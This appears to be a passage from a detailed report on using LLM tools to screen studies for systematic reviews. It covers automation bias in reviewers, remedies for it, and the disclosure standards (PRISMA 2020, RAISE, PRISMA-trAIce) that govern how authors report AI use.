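### What a suggestion does to a decision

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not alert them. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong "exclude", and an error of omission by never looking for the exercise trial because the software did not show it.

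*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports preregistered experiments on abstract screening. The researchers randomly assigned 977 people to see AI approval of the abstracts, AI disapproval, or no AI input. The participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals, and the AI's verdicts strongly and consistently swayed decisions in all three of these groups. The researchers also varied whether an abstract carried the name of a prestigious journal, an ordinary one or none. The journal name had much less effect, though a prestigious one led people to keep more irrelevant abstracts.

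Each participant received only one kind of AI input, whereas a reviewer with a real tool sees a mixture and can compare its decisions with thousands of abstracts, so the effect in practice may be larger or smaller. Even a moderate effect would matter, because it would reduce the benefit of a second reader. In the example, the tool wrongly rejects 5 of the 100 eligible studies. A reviewer who judges independently and misses 13.4% would catch 4.3 of those five on average. If seeing "exclude" led the reviewer to miss half of those 4.3, the expected loss would rise from 0.7 studies to 2.8. A reviewer who always followed the tool would lose all five.

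Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to checking extracted data. They recruited 2,784 people online, showed them ten tables from company reports, and asked whether a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. They had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. They then scored participants on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

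People who had to type the correct value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy changed little, from 66% without the extra step to 68% with it. Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures had a meaningful effect.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism probably helped partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Sceptical reviewers would catch far fewer errors per hour when checking a screening tool that makes five mistakes in 9,000 rejections.

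The type of error had the largest effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules on which emissions counted. Errors in difficult eligibility decisions are mostly of this last type. A reviewer would notice that the software had read 63 as 36, but might not notice that a study with a mean age of 63 could include many people over 65.

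The result about typing also matters for the design of screening software. Accepting an "exclude" takes one click, while overruling it means spending about seven minutes on the full text later. If the program also requires a reason for overruling, accepting becomes even more attractive. Programs could require a reason for both choices or for neither.

### Whether experts do better

Beck's participants were crowdworkers, and the screening experiments used students, graduates and professionals, who were not necessarily experienced reviewers. Experts know the subject and have a reputation to lose, so they might be better at resisting bad suggestions.

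Evidence from radiology suggests that experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The simulated AI made more errors than most hospitals would tolerate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real products.

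*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people screened innovations with AI advice. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly to the advice. Mouse tracking showed that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject an entry on objective grounds overruled them more often.

The best evidence on trained systematic reviewers comes from a later step of the review, judging the risk of bias in trials. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) recruited 41 volunteers, all but five of whom had completed at least one review. Each volunteer assessed four trials. For two of them, a program called RobotReviewer had already filled in its judgments and highlighted the supporting sentences. Reviewers worked about 25% faster with the program, after adjustment for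 differences between individuals. They left 91% of its 328 judgments unchanged but edited or replaced 38% of the highlighted passages.

The reviewers left 91% of RobotReviewer's judgments unchanged, but this figure is hard to interpret because nobody had established the right answers. If RobotReviewer was right 91% of the time, perfect reviewers would have left the same share unchanged. If it was right 80% of the time, the reviewers caught fewer than half of its errors. Their edits to the highlights at least show that they were reading the text. One concern in their comments was that highlights might draw attention away from the rest of the paper.

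Other studies with professionals also leave open whether seeing a tool's verdict changes an expert's mind. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer in live projects at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, but with only six reviewers. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, had five teams of professionals screen the same 2,472 abstracts, with the software replacing one human screener. Their aim was to measure the accuracy of this approach.

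### Explanations, lost skill and the opposite mistake

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Purdue University psychologist Macnamara (2026) proposes a trial of how an LLM's role affects errors in data extraction. Skilled researchers would extract data either without an LLM or with one acting as an assistant, an independent second coder or a judge. Others would then check their work for errors. Macnamara expects people to defer less to an "assistant" than to a "judge". If so, a team could change how much its reviewers defer to the tool just by renaming it.

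Macnamara also doubts that explanations are a safeguard. Detailed explanations increase trust and can lead people to rely on a system too much, while sparser ones can prompt them to question it. In the exercise trial, a busy reviewer might accept the explanation "the mean age is 63, so participants do not meet the criterion of 65 or over" because it sounds complete, but check the abstract if the tool gave only "exclude".

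Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Very simple explanations could also reinforce misplaced trust, as could very technical ones, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Shortening explanations is therefore not a reliable solution. Over-reliance fell when users put effort into verification, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that push users to check for themselves. For the exercise trial, the program could highlight "mean age 63" and prompt the user to check whether the abstract gives an age range.

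Over time, habitual users may lose the skill they need to catch errors. Macnamara argues that reliance on AI may weaken people's abilities even when they work without it. This is plausible for screening, because reviewers learn where a criterion's boundary lies by reading records that narrowly fail it, and a tool that rejects most records removes many of these. But the argument draws on research outside evidence synthesis, and nobody seems to have measured this effect in reviewers. A team could guard against it with little effort by having its members screen a few hundred records of each new review without the tool.

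People can also wrongly reject a tool that outperforms them. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Beck and colleagues cite evidence that it grows after people see an algorithm make a mistake, even if the algorithm does better than humans overall. Suppose a team sees its tool reject an obviously relevant trial and goes back to having one person screen. If the tool misses 5 of 100 eligible studies and a single reviewer misses 13, the team has made its review worse. Going back to two independent reviewers, who together miss two or three, would improve the review, but the team would need 300 hours to do it.

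At the abstract stage, a team can protect against reviewers' aversion to the tool by keeping any record that either the reviewer or the tool votes to include, as is usual with pairs of human screeners. A reviewer's distrust then cannot remove anything the tool has found. The team will have more full texts to read, but wrongly keeping a record adds only a few minutes of work, while wrongly excluding one may lose a study.

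### What the evidence says about the remedies

The most direct remedy for automation bias is for the expert to decide before seeing the tool's answer. In the systematic review *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, one reviewer rated each study's risk of bias without seeing the ratings Google's Gemini had produced, then compared the two sets and re-examined any study where they differed. The logic is strong because the tool's answer cannot influence a judgment the expert has already recorded, but no trial has tested this remedy in screening.

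Reviewers who decide before seeing the LLM's answer can still be biased when they compare the two. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. A reviewer who has rejected the exercise trial and then sees the LLM's "exclude" will probably feel confirmed, although both may have misread the abstract in the same way. Deciding first also requires someone to read the record, so a team can do this for every record only if it has 150 hours available. A team using a tool such as AISysRev, which can show the LLMs' answers beside the abstract, would have to record its own votes beforehand.

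Human reviewers commonly send disagreements to a third person, but Macnamara raises two objections to calling in a second human only when a person and an LLM disagree. First, the person who votes may also refine the prompt. Each revision then brings the LLM closer to that person's view, and the disagreements disappear without anyone having checked the view itself. Second, the extra human sees only a few unusual cases and never gets to know the literature. A team could have someone other than the voting reviewer write the prompt, and have the arbiter screen a batch of ordinary records first. Hiding which vote came from the AI would also make sense, given how strongly AI verdicts swayed people in the screening experiments. These measures are untested.

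The need for clear criteria is better documented. Huotala and colleagues list the structure and clarity of the criteria among the main influences on LLM screening, and Covidence's withheld feature failed for this reason. Mäntylä and colleagues sorted 108 disagreements between LLMs and people by cause. In about a third, the LLM had inferred a topic that the abstract did not support, such as testing AI instead of using AI for testing. About a sixth were about how broadly to read a key term. They recommend defining such terms, stating what falls just inside and just outside each one, and starting validation with borderline records, such as those on which several LLMs disagree. They also say that each recommendation still needs its own quantitative test.

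Moghaddam and Alipour suggest having an LLM invent borderline cases before screening starts. For example, it might invent a trial with a mean age of 63, and the team would have to decide what "65 or over" means for mixed groups while they can still amend the protocol.

A pilot then shows whether people and the tool apply the criteria in the same way. Hida and colleagues suggest piloting on 50 to 100 representative records, and advise against LLM screening when most records lack abstracts. A random pilot of that size can expose a badly worded criterion, but it will usually contain too few eligible studies to measure sensitivity. The pilot in *ARISMA* includes known eligible studies and ambiguous ones, so reviewers can see when the tool misses an eligible study.

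Review teams need to protect time for checking exclusions because nothing else in the workflow requires it. The work is also tedious. If a tool makes five mistakes in 9,000 rejections, a reviewer reads 1,800 records on average, or 27 hours' worth, to find each one. Romeo and Conti note that users trust a more accurate system more and are therefore less likely to check it, so the most accurate tools may be the hardest to supervise.

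Spending more time on a review does not guarantee more care. In Beck's experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy in the raw data, although longer work was associated with fewer missed errors in the statistical model. Hiding known eligible studies among the exclusions, as in an audit sample, would at least ensure that there are errors for reviewers to find.

Under the guideline by Moghaddam and Alipour, a person checks every exclusion the tool recommends until the tool reaches a sensitivity that the team set in advance. In the example, this takes 135 hours, only 15 fewer than reading all 10,000 records. A team that has time for this would do better to have that person screen all the records without seeing the tool's verdicts, which takes hardly any longer and avoids the bias that seeing them can cause.

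Under the same guideline, teams should define in the protocol when they will restrict or switch off the tool. They should also retest it after a new model version, an amended prompt or criterion, a new database, a missed benchmark study or a rise in the rate of human overrides. Moghaddam and Alipour developed the guideline from the literature and from interviews with 21 researchers and information specialists, and have not shown that reviews which follow it miss fewer studies. The override trigger also covers only a rising rate. A falling rate may mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped objecting, and only planted studies can distinguish the two.

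Mäntylä and colleagues changed their inclusion rule in a rapid review of AI in software testing because Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any mention of industry as evidence that a study took place in the software industry. Their usual rule, which kept a paper if either of two LLMs did, would have kept 228 of 445 papers, while the human judge kept 33. They switched to three LLMs and kept a paper only if all three did, which reduced the number to 43 but excluded three papers that the human judge had kept.

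This choice was sensible for a rapid review, and the reviewers disclosed it. But they made it partly to avoid having too many papers to analyse, and it made exclusion easier. In a review that aims to be complete, someone who does not benefit from a shorter list should have the authority to change or stop the tool.

### More than a signature

Authors remain formally responsible for a review whatever tools they use, but feeling responsible does not ensure oversight. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions. Authors' sign-off is meaningful only if they could have discovered that the tool was failing and done something about it.

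At a minimum, a subject expert must be able to open any rejected record. The expert must also judge a random batch of rejections, mixed with a few studies known to be eligible, without seeing the tool's verdicts or reasons. Before screening starts, the team has to write down how many eligible studies it will tolerate losing, and give someone the power to return to human screening if the batch suggests the tool has lost more. The team also has to store the human votes as first cast, or nobody can tell later whether the expert disagreed with the tool or only approved its list.

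This minimum check takes about nine hours for 300 rejected records and two judges. Even if they find no wrongly rejected studies, the tool could still have missed dozens, as the sampling calculations show. Failing the check can therefore show that a tool is bad, but passing it doesn't prove that the tool is good. For a review that will support a clinical guideline, one person should read every record before seeing any of the tool's suggestions. If nobody reads any of the rejected records, the expert who signs the falls review can vouch for the 1,000 records the team examined but has no basis for judging the other 9,000.

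## What reviews must disclose about AI, and what they do disclose

Outside readers of the finished falls review cannot open the team's software, so any check they make has to start from what the authors publish. Several sets of rules now cover what authors should publish about AI. They differ in how much detail they require and whom they bind, and none requires a log of individual screening decisions.

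### PRISMA 2020 and the joint position statement

The PRISMA 2020 checklist is older than LLM screening but covers automation. Authors have to report how many reviewers screened each record, whether the reviewers worked independently, and details of any automation tools they used to select studies. The flow diagram template has a line for records that automation tools marked as ineligible before screening. According to a note below it, authors who used such tools should give separate counts of the records excluded by people and by the tools.

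The word "details" is vague. "We used Rayyan to support screening" arguably gives some, but Rayyan can sort records, suggest verdicts or do both, so an auditor would learn only that software played some part. PRISMA 2020 also covers only reporting, so a team that let an LLM reject 9,000 records and checked none of them would comply fully by stating this. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 200 reviews that cite the checklist and concluded that authors often misuse it, for example as a guide to conducting a review.

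The joint position statement of November 2025 sets a higher standard for anyone who publishes with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI or the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under it, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI, with human oversight, if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigor or integrity. They must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including judgements about eligibility, but generally need not declare help with spelling or grammar. Rayyan's label "most likely to exclude" clearly suggests a judgement. It is less clear whether a ranking alone does, even though a stopping rule can cause low-ranked records to be excluded.

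Flemyng and colleagues ask authors who declare AI use to give the tool's name and version, the date, the stage of the review it affected and any modifications they made. Authors also have to report their interests in the tool, its limitations, and evidence that it is sound and suits the review. They should publish prompts, outputs, data sets and code "wherever possible and practical".

Published outputs would help an outside auditor most, because the auditor could look up the exercise trial and read the LLM's answer, or draw a random sample from the 9,000 rejected records. But the qualifier makes publication optional. A team on a commercial platform can reply that the vendor hides part of the prompt, or that copyright prevents it from republishing abstracts. Copyright need not prevent most audits, though, because the team could publish a list of record identifiers and decisions, and the auditor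 could fetch the abstracts from the databases.

The requirement to justify a tool also has a weakness. Flemyng and colleagues accept that a team may justify a tool by citing its properly justified use in another review of similar scope. But two reviews of fall prevention can have the same scope and quite different wording, and the performance of Covidence's withheld LLM feature depended heavily on how teams had worded their criteria. Flemyng and colleagues do advise teams that are unsure about a tool to pilot it in their own review, though they concede that this takes time and skill.

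### RAISE and the makers of tools

The position statement builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), recommendations written by more than 30 authors from organisations around the world. Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the project began with a survey that drew 164 responses. The group posted one paper in September 2024 and expanded it to three in 2025. The first has recommendations for each role in the field, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)* dates the third version to 13 March 2026.

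RAISE recommends that tool developers follow open science practices when they design, build and test a tool; be open about where it works best, its limits and their own interests; keep monitoring it after release; and contribute to the wider field. It says a report on a new tool should describe the data, how people labelled it, the validation methods, the errors, and whether others can obtain the code and data. For LLMs, developers should also keep the records they use to write prompts separate from those they use for evaluation, and consider how stable the answers are.

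No one can force a company to comply, but review teams can refuse to use its product. The third RAISE paper gives them a framework for deciding, with questions about a tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, usability and terms of use. A team then proceeds, proceeds with mitigations or does not proceed. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists reasons not to proceed, including performance claims that rest solely on developers' own studies and the lack of any way to monitor or audit the tool. The first reason would make a team hesitate to use otto-SR, whose accuracy figures come from its developers. Asking for missing information can also work, as some developers published it after Cochrane contacted them.

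The current advice for every LLM tool is to proceed with mitigations, and Thomas and Hair distinguish two of them. Verification means people check the outputs, which suits tasks such as drafting text. Validation means measuring how well the tool performs within the review itself, which Thomas and Hair consider necessary for any use of AI in screening. People normally verify only the records a tool keeps, so verification would not reveal the five lost studies.

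RAISE doesn't specify how good a tool has to be. The field has not agreed on a minimum sensitivity or on how confident a team should be that its tool reaches it. Two teams could therefore validate the same tool, get the same result, make opposite decisions about using it, and both comply with RAISE.

Flemyng's definition of human oversight is surprisingly undemanding. She argues that a team has provided oversight once it has taken responsibility, justified the tool and reported its use, and she describes oversight as "the conscious decision and justification to use AI". Under this definition, a team that had validated its tool could claim human oversight even if no one read the records the tool then rejected. The framework requires that someone be able to audit the tool's outputs, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

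James Thomas presented RAISE to a committee of the US National Academies in April 2026. The National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) discloses in its biographies that he designed EPPI-Reviewer. He also led the team that built Cochrane's RCT classifier, which RAISE uses as its worked example. The choice is defensible because few tools are so fully documented, but a commercial rival might reasonably ask for a second example.

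### Agencies and journals

Health technology assessment agencies, which advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, produce reviews and judge those that companies submit. One aim of NICE's position statement on AI in evidence generation, quoted in a King's College London library guide, is to help the agency's committee members and outside assessment groups understand and critique AI methods. NICE is also fairly open about its own practice, since an outsider can at least see from its public record on the RCT classifier which rule rejected a record.

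The German agency IQWiG supported the work of one of its information specialists, Claudia Lenkewitz, on RAISE, though this does not make RAISE the agency's policy. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, trains reviewers on an invented review commissioned by a government to inform national policy. In the example, AI may make the screening decisions only if it performs well enough, the software flags disagreements, and the team can audit every decision. Otherwise it may only make suggestions. These conditions are stricter than those in the joint position statement, and agencies are well placed to apply them because an assessor who doubts a company's review could ask for the screening log. A journal's readers can usually only write to the authors.

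Journals set their own rules on where authors disclose AI use and in how much detail. Research Synthesis Methods, a specialist journal, has detailed requirements for manuscripts that evaluate AI in reviews, partly because an LLM's output can vary with the prompt, the version and chance. These requirements don't cover reviews that merely use an AI tool. The assessment of 229 studies found that even evaluations of AI tools often lacked basic information.

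### PRISMA-trAIce and the separate count

In December 2025, researchers at an institute of aircraft production technology in Hamburg proposed PRISMA-trAIce, a supplement to PRISMA 2020 for reporting the use of AI in reviews in any discipline. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, 2025) describes a checklist of 14 items, although its table lists 17. The researchers took items from existing guidelines for reporting AI research, such as those for clinical trials of AI, kept those relevant to reviews and fitted them into PRISMA's structure.

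Several items cover steps where the reason for a decision can be lost. Under these items, authors report the format of a tool's output and any automated processing before people saw it, which would reveal a rule that treats missing answers as exclusions. They give settings such as temperature and the full prompt, or a detailed description if the prompt is very long. They also explain how they revised the prompt after a pilot, how they presented the AI's output to reviewers, whether the reviewers worked independently, and what proportion of the output people checked.

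The most useful disclosure requirement for auditing study selection is that the flow diagram must count AI and human exclusions separately at every stage where a team used AI. Suppose the falls team rejects 800 of the 1,000 abstracts its tool kept. A diagram with a single total would show 10,000 records screened and 9,800 excluded, which looks like an ordinary human review. The divided version shows 9,000 exclusions by the tool and 800 by people. An auditor who samples the tool's exclusions and finds no eligible studies also needs the 9,000 figure to calculate an upper limit on how many the tool missed.

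PRISMA 2020 already has a version of this count. The new diagram adds separate boxes for it and distinguishes AI that judges eligibility from simple software that removes duplicates.

The count works best when the tool screens first and alone. Under other arrangements, it can mislead:

- If the tool replaces the second reviewer, most exclusions are joint decisions and belong in neither column alone.
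- If reviewers see the tool's suggestion before voting, every exclusion counts as human, even if they followed the tool each time.
- If the team stops reading a ranked list at record 1,900, the tool has ranked the other 8,100 records but rejected none of them.

Authors could avoid most of the confusion by also reporting how many records no person read. That figure is 9,000 in the first arrangement, 8,100 for the ranked list, and zero for the other two. To show how far a visible suggestion swayed the reviewers, authors would also need a record of how the reviewers voted before they saw it.

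### The dispute over the name

The PRISMA Executive, the group that oversees the checklist and its official extensions, rejected the proposal in August 2026. In their letter *PRISMA-trAIce: A Name Without Endorsement*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) object that the developers did not follow the Executive's process, which starts with an application and requires consensus methods. They found very little information on how the developers chose the items. They also argue that the PRISMA name signals rigorous development, so authors might not know how to combine an unofficial checklist with the official ones.

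Holst and colleagues had conceded most of this in advance. They ran no Delphi study, in which experts vote in rounds until they converge, and did not test the checklist with users. They argue that a consensus process lasting several years could produce a guideline for outdated technology, and that unreported AI use is the greater danger in the meantime. They plan to keep the checklist on the code-sharing site GitHub, revise it every year using community comments, and eventually hand it to a steering committee.

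PRISMA's record supports them on speed. PRISMA-AI, a separate extension for reviews of clinical studies that use AI, entered the register in May 2022 with publication planned for that year, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*. In January 2026, PRISMA still listed it among 13 extensions in development, none of which concerned AI as a tool for doing reviews. The Executive has the better argument about the name, because a checklist that its developers call a starting point for consensus should not have a name that implies consensus already exists.

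In their letter, Moher and colleagues don't identify any item as wrong, and they agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools. They wrote that the Executive's members were developing this guidance with collaborators and would "soon" host it on the PRISMA website, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. Until it does, authors can use the Hamburg items as a supplement and describe them as unofficial. About 40 journal articles had cited *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* by November 2026, though many are papers about AI, not reviews that applied the checklist.

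### What published reviews disclose

*Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of disclosure so far, provides little information about screening. It covers 188 reviews with a dedicated statement about AI. In 173 of them (92%), the authors reported using AI only for writing, such as proofreading or improving the flow of the text. Two reviews gave a general description of what the LLM did and two others shared prompts. None of those four used an LLM for screening; three used ChatGPT only for writing, and the fourth also used it to generate statistical code.

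These figures may understate how often review teams screen with AI. Bastounis and colleagues searched Google Scholar in May 2025 for phrases such as "Declaration of Generative AI", which publishers require at the end of articles, because a broad search returned masses of papers about AI and could still miss disclosures. Their sample would therefore exclude a team that ranked its records in ASReview and reported this only in the methods section, or one that used an LLM without disclosing it. About 70% of the reviews came from Elsevier or journals it supports, so the sample largely reflects how authors fill in one publisher's form. In a survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, most respondents had used an automation tool, most often for sorting search results. The survey counted people, not reviews, but it suggests that much screening with software is never reported in an AI declaration.

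The finding that only two prompts were shared is also weaker evidence of poor disclosure than it seems. A missing prompt has no bearing on study selection in the 173 reviews that used AI only to polish text, and the other 15 reviews are too few to estimate how openly teams report screening. A proper audit would involve taking a random sample of all recent reviews, reading their methods sections and flow diagrams, and asking the review teams about tools they had not mentioned.

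The same study is more informative about ordinary reporting. Only 97 of the 188 reviews (52%) reported that two people had independently screened titles and abstracts. Twelve reported that they had not, and 79 gave no information. For full texts, 58 reported double screening and 115 gave no information. Authors claimed to follow a reporting checklist in 154 reviews, but backed up the claim properly in only 93. In the others, they cited an outdated version, used the wrong checklist or documented it too poorly. If authors leave out whether one or two people screened, they will probably leave many more gaps when answering a longer list of questions about AI, unless editors check the answers.

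In *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) plan to match each health review from 2023 to 2025 that used AI for more than writing with two reviews that report no AI use. The matched reviews will have similar publication dates and subjects, and either all or none will include a meta-analysis. Two people will rate each review's methods on a 13-point scale adapted from AMSTAR 2, a standard appraisal tool. The team will also score AI disclosure in six areas: the tool, its version or date, the stage of use, the prompts or settings, human oversight, and data handling. The study is under way, and the team expects to publish results in mid-2027.

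Unreported AI use could make the comparison look more reassuring than it should. If AI-assisted reviews truly score one point lower, and three in ten of the comparison reviews used AI without reporting it, the measured gap would shrink to 0.7 points. Jay and colleagues recognise this effect, but they plan a non-inferiority analysis, which tests whether AI-assisted reviews are worse by more than a set margin, and a smaller gap makes that test easier to pass. They also class Covidence as conventional software without embedded AI, although it sorts records with a machine-learning model and includes the RCT classifier. AMSTAR 2 scores depend on whether a team searched widely and worked in duplicate, so a review can score well despite having lost a trial that would have changed its result.

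### What full compliance would leave open

The table compares what the falls review would have to report under three sets of rules. A Cochrane review has to meet both the joint statement and the journal's own reporting standard, so the first two columns can apply to the same review.

| Auditor's question | PRISMA 2020 | Joint statement | PRISMA-trAIce |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many records did the tool exclude? | Yes | Not specified | Yes, at each stage |
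| Which tool and version? | "Details" of the tool | Yes, with the date | Yes |
| Which prompt? | Not specified | Where practical | Yes, or a detailed description |
| What share of the tool's output did people check? | Not specified | Steps taken to verify | Yes |
| How many eligible studies did the tool lose? | Not specified | Not specified | Only if the team measured it |
| What did the tool decide about one particular record? | Not specified | Where practical | Not specified |

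The last two rows matter most for a lost study. Under all three sets of rules, the team could publish the model's name, the prompt and a count of 9,000 exclusions. A reader who knew of the exercise trial still could not tell whether the search had missed it or the LLM had rejected it. None of the rules requires the team to read a random sample of the rejections. Holst and colleagues ask for a performance evaluation only where it is "applicable and feasible". The joint statement's call for validation comes closer, but a team may meet it with a small pilot with few eligible studies.

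Authors also cannot disclose what they do not know, so even an honest methods section will be incomplete if a vendor wraps the team's criteria in a hidden prompt or replaces the model halfway through screening without telling the authors. The RAISE recommendations to developers address this, but they are voluntary. A checklist cannot reveal that a team left its use of AI out of the report altogether, because a list of included studies looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose them.

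A data file would close the gap in reporting on individual records better than a longer checklist would. *PRISMA 2020: strengthening transparency and usefulness of systematic reviews* recommends that reviewers report how they preserved an auditable record of the research process, a step towards such a file. The organisers of a project on the EQUATOR Network's list want reviewers to go further and publish every decision they make in finding and selecting studies, in machine-readable files that tag the eligibility decision at each stage of screening. If another tag recorded whether a person or a tool made each decision, a reader could look up the exercise trial in seconds. The group registered the project in October 2020, and EQUATOR still lists it as under development.
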